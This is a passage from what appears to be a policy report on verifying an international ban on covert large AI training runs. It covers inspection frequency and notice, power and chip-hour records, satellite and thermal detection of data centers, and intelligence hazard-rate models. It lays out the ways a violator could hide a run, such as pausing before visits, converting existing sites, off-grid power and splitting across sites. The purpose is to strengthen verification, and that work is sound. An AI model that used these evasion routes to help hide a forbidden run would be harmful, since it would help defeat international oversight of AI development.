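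If the operator chooses the moment, it can save a checkpoint just before stopping and lose almost no work. If it has to stop suddenly, it loses whatever the chips have done since the last checkpoint, which would average 90 minutes if it saved one every three hours. Most of the cost is the time that the chips spend away from the forbidden work. If visits are m days apart and each costs the violator c days, the run takes

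58 / (1 − c/m) days

The table assumes c is three days, with one to prepare the site and two for the visit. Restarting the run takes only hours, so it makes little difference.

| Average time between visits | Length of the run | Days added |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 60 days | 2 |
| 30 days | 64 days | 6 |
| 19 days | 69 days | 11 |
| 10 days | 83 days | 25 |
| 7 days | 101 days | 43 |
| 5 days | 145 days | 87 |

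Monthly visits may not guarantee detection after all, because a violator can pause the run for each one and lose only six days. If inspectors check only what the chips are doing during the visit, d is close to zero and they will probably never detect the run. Weekly visits would slow the run substantially, but inspectors would then be on site two days out of every seven, and it might be simpler for them to stay permanently. Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent, since it keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant in the country.

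### How much notice inspectors give

A violator can pause in time only if it knows inspectors are coming. Existing agreements differ a lot in how much warning they give.

| Type of inspection | Notice and access |
|---|---|
| IAEA complementary access | At least 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already visiting the site |
| IAEA routine inspections | At least 24 hours for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, usually a week for other material; the agency may make some inspections at random without notice |
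| Chemical Weapons Convention challenge inspections | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country, then up to 108 hours until it gets access to the site |
| New START | At least 32 hours before the team reaches the country, then up to 24 hours to take it to the site after it has named the site |
| MIRI draft, challenge inspections | Access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision |

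Complementary access lets IAEA inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material and activities beyond the places they routinely check. Inspectors who are already on a site can ask to see another building with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances, which leaves little time to prepare the building.

The IAEA's short-notice random inspections happen on unpredictable dates with little warning. At some nuclear fuel plants, operators also have to submit regular declarations before they know whether inspectors will come, so they can't adjust the figures to suit a visit. A data center could do the same by filing each day's list of jobs before inspectors chose at random whether to visit.

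New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors named the site only after they arrived in the country, so the host knew a visit was coming but not which base to prepare. AI inspectors could do the same in a country with many declared data centers. A cautious violator would then have to pause its run whenever a team landed, even if the team was going to another site. If a country had 20 declared sites and inspectors visited each once a year on average, the violator would have to pause 20 times a year instead of once.

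A few days' notice does limited harm at an undeclared site, where the chips themselves are the evidence. Nobody can remove 50,000 chips from a building in a day, and the five days that a chemical weapons challenge inspection can take is probably too short as well. At a declared site, the operator only has to change what the chips are doing, and even two hours' notice is probably enough to stop a job. Very short notice still helps, because it leaves the operator less time to prepare a convincing explanation and consistent records.

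The MIRI draft allows officials to watch a suspected site during the 24 hours before access and to search people and vehicles as they leave. This should prevent anyone from removing hardware, but it can't prevent an operator from stopping a run. The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but changes how states approve them. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours, whereas the draft requires every council member to agree. The convention's rule seems much better for giving inspectors quick access.

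### Records that show a pause

The reference run takes about 70 million chip-hours however often it pauses. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch it in progress if they can find out what happened between visits, and several kinds of continuous record could help them do that.

- Seals show whether anyone has opened a rack or network cabinet. They can reveal that an operator has added chips or changed the wiring for a visit, but not what the chips have computed.
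- Cameras show people and equipment moving. They are most useful for confirming that no chips have left and that nobody has interfered with the other monitoring devices.
- Power logs show when the load changes. At full power, 50,000 H100s draw about 35 megawatts, so an unexplained stop would be obvious. To hide it, the operator would need other work of a similar size ready to start.
- Chip-hour accounts show where the time went. A three-day pause on 50,000 chips frees 3.6 million chip-hours, which the operator must report as idle time or assign to other jobs. It must also invent jobs to cover the time spent on the forbidden run.

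A pause that follows notice of an inspection can be evidence of a covert run. Suppose the load at a site changes sharply without explanation on one day in ten. The chance that this happens by coincidence after three notices in a row is one in 1,000. If there are only two visits during the run, the chance is one in 100, so the evidence is weaker. Inspectors could collect more evidence with little effort by sometimes giving notice and then not coming, because a cautious violator would still have to pause. Operators could reasonably object to preparing for many visits that never took place, so the parties would have to agree on a limit.

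Complete records would also make fixed schedules useful again, because each visit would cover everything since the last one and a pause on the day of the visit would hide nothing. Visits every 33 days, as in the earlier calculation, would then be enough. Random visits would still help check that nobody had tampered with the recorders. The parties should treat an unexplained gap in the records as a breach, because otherwise a violator could switch the recorders off.

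Nuclear inspectors already work this way on a large scale. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals worldwide. But cameras and seals suit nuclear material better than computation, because material has to be physically moved to be diverted. For AI, power logs and chip-hour accounts would have to provide most of the evidence of what happened between visits.

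### What AI proposals say about inspectors and access

Wasil and colleagues describe how inspectors would visit a data center to assess its size and check that its hardware complies with the rules. At a developer's offices, the inspectors would interview staff, audit documents and training records, and possibly review code. Interviews could be especially useful against a run that pauses, since the engineers who stop and restart it know why.

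The MIRI draft is more specific, giving governments 120 days to move all chip clusters above the limit into declared facilities. Inspectors should be able to reach any such facility from an airport with scheduled international flights within, for example, 12 hours. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working until the joint technical body had certified their destruction, which would make it harder to claim that missing chips had failed.

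To verify declared facilities continuously, the joint body could choose among on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors, on-chip mechanisms, declared workloads and repeated computation. If the available methods couldn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and monitors would continuously verify that they stayed off. Checking that chips are off is far easier than checking that a busy site is doing permitted work, and the operator would have no run to pause.

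For training runs that need approval, the joint body could ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the facility. For a challenge inspection, both the inspected country and the requesting country would have to approve the team. The draft also calls for lists of approved inspectors, which would be essential to keep approving the team from using up the 24 hours.

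Daley examines a looser agreement, under which the United States and China could continue training large models but would have to declare each large run in advance. A joint secretariat would compare tamper-evident records with chip inventories and request "managed access" (access with agreed limits) when the evidence suggested a violation. Because inspections would depend on prior evidence, the time to detection would include the time needed to notice a discrepancy. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure as complementary approaches whose mechanisms vary in maturity.

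Every proposal has to balance access against secrecy. Daley, drawing on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, warns that the access a state needs to confirm another state's compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later conflict. To limit this risk, the MIRI draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centers, and relies more on automated methods there. This may be necessary to get governments to sign, but inspectors would have the least access at some of the sites where a government could most easily hide a run.

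## Finding undeclared sites: new buildings and converted ones

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. To find an undeclared one, monitors have to look for the large building, heavy power connection and cooling equipment that 50,000 chips need. A violator who builds on empty land gives monitors months to notice, but one who moves the chips into an existing data center or factory may give them hardly any warning.

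### What the reference run needs

The chips alone draw about 35 MW, but their servers also contain processors, memory and network equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a profile of xAI's first data center in Memphis, the site's first 100,000 H100s came with 139 MW of computing equipment, or about 1.4 kW per chip. The reference cluster would therefore need about 70 MW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that cooling and other overheads add 20–40% at peak, so the site would need a supply of 83–97 MW. Epoch AI estimates that data centers typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average. A site that trained around the clock would be near the top of that range, so its average draw, including cooling, would be about 70 MW.

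Other chips would change the figure a lot. The table uses the profiles in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls.

| Chips | Example | Power per H100-equivalent | Computing equipment for the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Colossus 1, first phase | 1.4 kW | 70 MW |
| B200 and B300 | Colossus 2 | 0.85 kW | 43 MW |
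| H20 | Alibaba's site in Zhangbei | 5.3 kW | 264 MW |

A violator limited to H20s would need almost four times as much power as one with H100s to do the same training run in the same time, which would make its site easier to find. A violator with the latest chips could do that run at a smaller site each year, because computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

The building need not be huge. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents take up roughly 2,000 square metres, so the reference cluster would need about 10,000 square metres, or nearly one and a half football pitches. The power and cooling equipment can take up much more land. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1's main building covers 0.07 square kilometres, while the whole site, including its substations, covers 0.39.

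Cooling is the hardest part to hide. At a Google data center in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each can remove about 210 MW of heat, so the 70 MW reference cluster would need three or four such towers. Air-cooled chillers are smaller, so a site needs more of them. Colossus 2 had 121 when its chillers could support 200 MW, and at that ratio the reference cluster would need about 42. If each had 24 fans, like those at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the cluster would have about 1,000 fans on the roof or beside the building.

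The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what analysts can recognise in satellite images. Resolution here means the width of ground that one pixel covers.

| Feature | Appearance | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and new buildings | Bare ground, then a large pale roof | About 10 m |
| Substation | Grey lot with steel frames and transformers, though some are indoors | 50 cm |
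| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans | 50 cm |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | 50 cm |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with many small fans | Finer than 30 cm to see the fans |

Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation. A covert site might not have generators, because a training run can resume from its last checkpoint after a power cut.

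### How often satellites look

Low-resolution images of a given place are available about every three days, according to Epoch AI, and those from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are free. Clouds spoil many of them. If two in three were cloudy, analysts would get a clear view every nine days on average, and the chance of going a month without one would be under 2%. High-resolution images are sporadic unless someone orders them, and recent ones cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each. SynMax, which sells satellite analysis, reports in *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) that it monitored 138 American projects every week.

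A wait of a week or two hardly matters when a building takes months to put up. It takes longer to work out which of a country's many construction sites deserve a closer look.

### How long new construction takes

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub is a public database of large AI data centers and their construction histories. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) reported that the sites covered at launch took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1,000 MW. The reference run needs less than a tenth of that power, so the time to the first working cluster is more relevant.

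| Project | First work to first large cluster | First work to the end of a 58-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Typical large training site | About 15 months | About 17 months |
| Colossus 2 | 233 days | 291 days |
| Alibaba's modular design | About 100 days | About 158 days |

The first row is an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for builders such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, quoted in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The second uses Epoch AI's dates and runs from the first land clearing next to an existing building to a cluster of 278,000 H100-equivalents. The third is Alibaba's own figure, from TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud plans to more than double global modular data center capacity* (2026), and may leave out work done before the modules arrive.

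A smaller site would not necessarily be quicker to build. SynMax found that large projects now finish at least as fast as small ones, and that the median build time is five months shorter than its earlier baseline. The fastest project it identified was one of Meta's, where the company put chips in weatherproof tents while the permanent buildings were still under construction. The first structures appeared 56 days after land clearing began.

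Satellite images can reveal a project before its owner announces it. The Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates is designed for 100 MW, close to what the reference run needs. The Federation of American Scientists found fenced construction yards there in an image from May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. Images also contradicted Khazna's April 2025 report that the steel structures were complete. An image taken that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* dates the start of land clearing for a large Chinese site in Inner Mongolia to late March 2024.

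But monitors can see a building site for months without knowing what it is for. Land clearing, foundations, steel and roofing look much the same for a data centre as for a warehouse, and the cooling equipment and substation usually come near the end. In Epoch AI's timeline of Colossus 2, the first image showing chillers is from 41 days before the first cluster started, though workers may have installed them earlier. If monitors recognised a covert site only 41 days before its first training step, and needed 25 days to reach a finding as in the earlier inspection example, they would finish 16 days before that step and 74 days before the end of the reference run.

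A dispute over access could easily use up that small margin. Monitors would have more time if they investigated large buildings at the roofing stage, since Epoch AI assumes by default that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. Investigating this early would also cause many more false alarms, because most large buildings are not data centers. Images of the unfinished interior may help identify data centers, because the layout of the foundations can show where rows of racks will go.

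### Measuring a known site

Once Epoch AI knows about a site, it estimates the site's size in several steps:

1. It collects satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and company statements. A permit may list every diesel generator and its capacity.
2. It identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and their fans.
3. It estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
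4. It converts the total into the power of the computing equipment:

   computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

5. It divides this by the power each chip needs, usually after inferring the chip type from the owner's purchases and the date.

The overhead in step 4 allows for heat from sources other than the computers. Epoch AI says the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, depending on how operators run the equipment. Its errors have been smaller in practice. It expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and in Omaha its estimate almost exactly matched a permit. But it made at least one large mistake, at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size.

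For a covert site, it is safer to assume the estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, since monitors would probably have no permits to check against. An estimate of 70 MW could then mean anything from 35 to 140 MW, or 25,000 to 100,000 H100s, and the reference run could take from 116 days at the low end of that power range to 29 days at the high end. Uncertainty about chip type can matter even more. With 70 MW of computing equipment, the run would take about 35 days on the chips at Colossus 2 and 219 days on H20s. Monitors who have only an image should plan for the shortest plausible run.

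### Discovering an unknown one

Before Epoch AI can count a site's fans, it has to find the site, and it usually starts with company announcements, news, social media and other databases. For example, it first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. Knowing the county, its researchers searched images for newly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centers near one of Meta's in Ohio. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes a similar search through investor presentations, local news and county records.

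The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, partly because the buildings can look too generic to identify.

Epoch AI's coverage gives some idea of the difficulty. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30–79%, up from about 15% a year earlier. The missing share is not a failure rate, because the group concentrates on large sites and on the United States and has no mandate to search every country. But Epoch says that some data centers are so obscure that it will find no news, rumors or database entries about them, and that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. The reference cluster could fit in a site of that size. Standard Amazon data centers can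 also house tens of thousands of AI chips without having obvious fans outside.

Software could search more systematically. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data center above 10 MW in its test images but missed all four smaller ones. The reference cluster is well above 10 MW. However, this was a single analysis, and nobody was trying to conceal the sites. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore concludes that monitors could find most ordinary sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but could not rule out deliberately hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000. The reference cluster is in the middle of that range. Baker and colleagues add that underwater or otherwise hidden data centers with strong security would be hard to find, and that images are most useful when combined with inspections of suspicious sites.

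### When the building already exists

xAI built Colossus 1 inside a former Electrolux factory. The first visible work, a new road, appeared on 24 April 2024. About 25,000 H100-equivalents were in operation 109 days later, and 100,000 after 131 days. According to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, the buyer had acquired the factory the previous December without an announcement, and the public learned of the project on 5 June, 42 days after the road appeared. A new road at an old factory would have been weak evidence of anything.

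If the reference run had started when the 100,000 chips were ready, it would have ended on 30 October. The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power supplier, approved the site's full 150 MW grid connection eight days later. Monitors who relied on that approval would have been too late, although a local utility vote in July gave an earlier clue.

Even this conversion involved a lot of outdoor work, because the factory had only an 8 MW supply. Other conversions may need less outdoor work. OpenAI's planned site in Lordstown, Ohio, is a former Foxconn factory that already has a substation, and it will probably draw power from the grid, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Builders of such a site would still have to add cooling.

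Converting an existing data center may require no changes outside the building. If the site already supplies and cools 70 MW of ordinary servers, the violator can replace them with AI servers of the same total power, perhaps after changing pipes and cables indoors. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists an xAI site in Atlanta with about 11,000 H100-equivalents, where an image from July 2026 shows no significant change to the building since August 2025. No one could determine from two such images whether the operator had replaced the chips in between. There are also many data centers where a violator could hide a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount.

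Construction gives monitors about 15 months of warning at a typical new site, four months at a converted factory like Colossus 1, and possibly none at an existing data center. There, they have the 58 days of the run plus the time the violator spends installing and testing chips.

Deliveries are one remaining clue. At eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, 50,000 chips fill about 1,560 racks. If a truck carries 20 racks, that is 78 truckloads, or fewer than three a day over a month. Analysts are unlikely to spot these trucks in satellite images of a busy industrial site, so deliveries are more useful to monitors who have informants or purchase records.

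Added cooling is a better clue when the old building was not a data center. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A search of 100,000 buildings in the smaller group would find about 3,000 with a tower, far too many to inspect. But if owners replace towers every 20 years, comparing images over time would narrow the list to about 150 buildings with a new tower in any year. The MIRI draft's 20 challenge inspections would still cover only 13% of those.

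### Heat seen from orbit

Ordinary images can show that a chiller exists but not whether it is running. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image of a bitcoin mining center in Rockdale, Texas. Analysts could tell active chillers, transformers and electrical yards from dormant ones. At that resolution, each of the large fans in Omaha would span only one or two pixels, so the image shows which blocks of equipment are working but little about individual units.

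The Texas test was also easy. SatVu did not name the site, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale has a mine that uses 700 MW, ten times the reference run's average. A closer match in size is a 50 MW data hall that a drone photographed for SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*. Its operator had reported an October 2025 startup and the cooling units were on the roof, but they were uniformly cold, so the hall was not yet running. Drones capture more detail than satellites but need access to the airspace, which a suspected state can refuse.

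Thermal satellite images would show when the chillers at a new or empty building first warmed up, which would date the start of operation to within one satellite pass. SatVu launched its second thermal satellite in March 2026, and a future constellation could revisit a site up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. Thermal images would help much less with a building that was already hot, because replacing ordinary servers with AI servers of the same power would barely change the heat. A bitcoin mine would hide a conversion similarly well, although AI servers usually need better cooling than mining machines, and that equipment might be visible.

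### Electricity and fuel records

Utilities commonly meter large customers every 15 to 60 minutes. Someone with access to those readings could notice a new 70 MW load within a day. A data center's demand is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night.

Identifying the cause is harder because smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW. That averages 75 MW each, so the reference run would look like a typical American cryptocurrency mine. A violator could also take over the grid connection of a factory that already used 70 MW. Total power use would stay the same, but the daily pattern might change, and the factory would stop shipping goods.

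Access is a bigger obstacle than metering. The utility or grid operator, which is state-owned in many countries, holds the detailed data. A government running a covert project could refuse to share the readings or alter them. Outsiders often have only totals, and 70 MW is easy to miss in those because it is only about 0.6% of New York City's peak demand. The US Energy Information Administration also publishes its monthly electricity figures about two months late. If the reference run began on 1 March, it would end on 28 April, before the March figures came out in late May. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests cross-checking electricity data with grid connection requests, building permits, water use and satellite images. Connection requests are the most promising of these for early warning, because a customer normally files one before it can draw the power.

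A site can also avoid the grid. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that the two Memphis-area sites have about 1,500 MW of their own generating capacity, and that only Colossus 1 has a grid supply, of 300 MW. Monitors would then have to look for turbines and fuel. Generating 70 MW at 40% efficiency takes about 400,000 cubic metres of natural gas a day, or 420,000 litres of diesel, which would fill 14 tanker trucks of 30,000 litres each. A pipeline operator would have a record of the gas, and a line of tankers would be visible from above.

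The turbines are visible too. xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines at Colossus 1, but aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. A state has options that a company lacks, such as naval reactors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the United States has at least 100 of them, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. One of the larger ones could power the reference run without any fuel deliveries.

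### Whether to search for buildings or track chips

*Mechanisms to Verify* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers. A violator could divide a run among clusters of about 5,000 chips, each needing only about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. The paper expects that a state could hide a cluster of that size. Most data centers also contain no chips that an AI agreement would need to regulate. In 2024, more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI. Inspecting every large site would waste effort and intrude on places such as those that run classified government networks. The paper also argues that the supply chain is narrow enough to watch, since fewer than 20 factories are needed to make AI chips.

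The first argument is strongest for small clusters. Gathering 50,000 chips in one place makes a target ten times as large, and a violator who splits them up loses efficiency and has to run more sites. The supply chain argument applies to future production but not to chips that have already left the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Further research could probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for 20 reference clusters. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't always reveal where it is.

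Analysts can begin searching for buildings without anyone's permission, whereas chip tracking needs manufacturers, registers and usually inspectors. The search also provides a check on those registers, since a government that falsified its chip records would still have to cool the chips. Because satellite companies keep their old images, if a register shows 50,000 chips missing in June, analysts can look through the previous year's images for buildings that gained cooling equipment.

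Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both, with more weight on chips when the opponent is a state. That seems right for converted sites, where the building may reveal almost nothing. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that if the parties can track all new chips, they need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. That search would have to cover old data centers as well as new construction, because a violator could have filled an old one with chips before signing.

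## Relying on intelligence alone

If an agreement provides for no inspections and no chip reports, each state must rely on what it can collect without the other's consent. Arms control negotiators call this national technical means, a term that originally meant mainly satellites and intercepted signals, but spies, defectors and trade records matter at least as much for finding hidden chips. States are in this position now because no agreement is in force. Even under an agreement with strong inspections, they would need intelligence to tell inspectors which undeclared buildings to visit.

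### What each source can reveal

Most intelligence sources are better at exposing the preparations for a covert run than the run itself.

| Source | Stage it is most likely to reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Informants | Any stage, including the decision to start | Nobody can control when they come forward |
| Intercepted communications | Planning, buying and hiring | Analysts must know whose messages to read |
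| Cyber collection | Planning, or training if it reaches the project's own computers | The cluster may have no outside connection |
| Procurement and customs records | Gathering chips and cooling equipment | Records arrive late and seldom show the final user |
| Missing scientists | Recruitment | People change jobs for many innocent reasons |

The last row has a precedent from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A halt in publishing would be a weaker clue for AI, since many leading developers already keep their best methods secret.

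Procurement can expose a project before it has working equipment. In October 2003 American and European authorities intercepted centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. But a part or a chip seldom shows what its buyer intends, so analysts often need someone with inside access. In 2007 Israeli agents reportedly copied photographs of the inside of a Syrian reactor from an official's computer. Satellite images already showed the building, but its outer walls hid the reactor's shape.

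The US Commerce Department looks for smuggled chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and checks on buyers abroad, according to the CSET interview by Tavenner. Only the buyer checks resemble an inspection. Feldgoise says these methods detect smuggling, but that enforcement should aim to break up large rings because preventing all smuggling is impossible.

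### How long past programmes stayed hidden

Secret nuclear and biological programmes give some idea of how long it takes to detect a covert effort through intelligence alone. The dates below are approximate, because governments have released only part of what they knew.

| Programme | Start | First known outside suspicion | Public exposure | Start to suspicion | Start to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
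| Natanz, Iran: uranium enrichment | About 2001 | By 2002 | August 2002 | 1–2 years | 1–2 years |
| Fordow, Iran: uranium enrichment | 2006–07, disputed | By 2007 | September 2009 | Up to 1 year | 2–3 years |
| Al Kibar, Syria: reactor | 2001 | 2005 | 2007–08 | 4 years | 6–7 years |
| Iraq: electromagnetic uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 1991 | 9 years | 9 years |
| Soviet Union: biological weapons | 1975 | By 1980 | 1992 | 5 years | 17 years |

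The lags for Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar start when construction began. The lag for the Soviet programme, which predated the international ban on biological weapons, starts in the year the ban took effect. Other starting points would give very different lags. Counting from the mid-1980s, when Iran began work on centrifuges, would make the lag for Natanz about 17 years.

Iraq's lag is the most worrying, because inspectors were in the country the whole time. They regularly visited declared material at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre but did not detect the secret work in other buildings there. Foreign governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, but they missed its largest enrichment effort, which used a method other countries had abandoned as inefficient. A defector described the effort after the 1991 Gulf War.

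The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can have evidence of a treaty violation for years without knowing its scale. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow the next year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to understand the programme's size only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

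Intelligence still came early enough in several of these cases. Opponents exposed Natanz and Fordow before either plant had enriched any uranium, and Israel bombed Al Kibar before the reactor started. But these facilities took years to build. If a violator needed only 58 days to train a model once its chips were in place, even the shortest lags in the table could be too long.

The table also leaves out undiscovered programmes, so it makes intelligence look faster and more reliable than it is, and no one knows by how much.

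### The hazard-rate model

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that someone detects a violation that has escaped detection so far. If the rate λ stays constant, the chance of detection within time t follows the same formula as for random inspections:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

If a hidden project has a 20% chance of being detected each year, the detection rate λ is −ln(0.8), or about 0.22 per year. The overall chance of detection depends heavily on how long the project has to stay hidden.

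| Period | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| First 33 days of the reference run | 2.0% |
| Whole reference run, 58 days | 3.5% |
| First diverted chip to usable model, 268 days | 15% |
| 2 years | 36% |
| 5 years | 67% |
| 10 years | 89% |

The first row leaves 25 days to reach a finding before the run ends, as in the earlier inspection example. The third row uses the earlier example of a violator who builds a new site. Intelligence services would need a hazard rate of about 4.4 a year, roughly 20 times higher, to have an even chance of detecting the reference run while it is under way.

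The historical cases fit the 20% assumption well. Using the midpoint of each range, the total time before anyone outside is known to have suspected the five programmes was about 20 years. If the hazard rate is constant, five detections in 20 years give a rate of 0.25 a year, or a 22% annual chance of detection. With only five cases, the statistical uncertainty in that annual chance runs from about 8% to 40%. Even at 40%, the chance of detecting the reference run in 58 days would be 8%.

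Missing cases could lower the estimate much further. If five other programmes had each stayed hidden for 20 years, the rate would fall to 5 detections in 120 years, or about 4% a year.

#### Staff, chips and sites

A constant rate is a convenient simplification. A larger project should be easier to detect, because more people know about it and more equipment changes hands. One way to include this is to add up the risks:

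λ = people × yearly risk per person + yearly risk from equipment

Suppose 1,000 people know about a project and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. Together they contribute 0.10 to the hazard rate. If buying and running the chips contributes another 0.12, the total is 0.22, about the same as before. Doubling the staff would raise the yearly chance of detection to 27%, and cutting it to 100 people would lower it to 12%. These risks are invented, but they show how automation could make a project harder to detect by reducing its staff. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that advanced AI would let secret research proceed with fewer people than past secret corporate projects needed. The same essay guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after developing it. If so, companies already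 keep important results quiet for longer than the reference run lasts.

Splitting the run among many sites would make it more likely that at least one is discovered. Matching the reference cluster would take 3,125 sites with 16 H100-equivalents each. If each site had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery a year, the combined hazard rate would be 3.1 per year, and the chance that someone found at least one site within 58 days would be 39%. The network would probably take longer than 58 days because it is less efficient, which would increase the chance further. This supports MIRI's view that an evader is highly unlikely to keep an illicit distributed operation secret. After finding one site, investigators would still have to trace the others.

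#### What silence tells monitors

The hazard rate can also rise as a project ages, because former employees accumulate, purchase records spread to more places and equipment needs replacing. If the rate starts at zero and rises steadily to give the same 67% chance of detection over five years, the chance in the first 58 days is only 0.1%, compared with 3.5% at a constant rate. Rates estimated from long programmes may therefore greatly overstate the chance of detecting short ones. A violator who kept an idle cluster hidden for five years before using it would face about a 7% chance of detection during the run.

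The average yearly chance of detection may be lower, however, among projects that have survived for years, because monitors find the careless ones first. Suppose half of all projects are careless and have a 50% chance of detection each year, while the other half are careful and have a 5% chance. Monitors find 27.5% of all projects in the first year. Nearly all the projects that survive five years are careful ones, so monitors find only about 7% of the remainder in the sixth year.

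A lack of reports is therefore weaker reassurance than it may seem. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden project. If they have a 20% chance of detecting such a project each year, five years without a report should lower their estimate to about 8%, while 58 days without one should lower it only to 19%. Intelligence alone can provide some confidence that no large project has been running for years, but almost no evidence against a run that began last month.

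### Chip smuggling as a test case

Smuggled AI chips offer more recent evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is enough for 13 reference clusters, and the lower bound is enough for almost six. The median is also about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

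The estimate combines two methods. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say disappeared from legitimate supply chains, then corrects for false allegations, failed deliveries and undetected cases. It gives a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each handles, with an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, and gives about 700,000. Epoch AI gives more weight to the first because it rests on specific cases. (The combined median is close to the higher figure because averaging two skewed distributions pushes the median up.)

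The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling is detected. Public allegations account for about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the model assumes a median detection rate of about 25%. The article's main text gives a range of 10–80%, while a note gives 10–60%. Studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced the choice of rate, so it is an informed guess rather than a measurement of how often chip smuggling is detected. If the 25% rate is right, investigators had exposed about a quarter of the smuggled chips roughly a year after the average one was smuggled, close to the 20% a year assumed above.

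CSET's figures provide little independent check. The introduction to the interview by Tavenner cites an outside estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, close to Epoch AI's count of 466,000 physical chips. Feldgoise says that indictments and reporting have revealed over ten schemes, and that it matters a lot whether 50% or 90% of the smuggling remains hidden. The number of hidden chips would equal the number found in the first case and be nine times as large in the second.

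Detection is also very uneven. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the publicly alleged computing power. Without them, the public record would contain about 30,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the reference run needs.

#### How late the news came

The public learned of most of this months or years after it happened.

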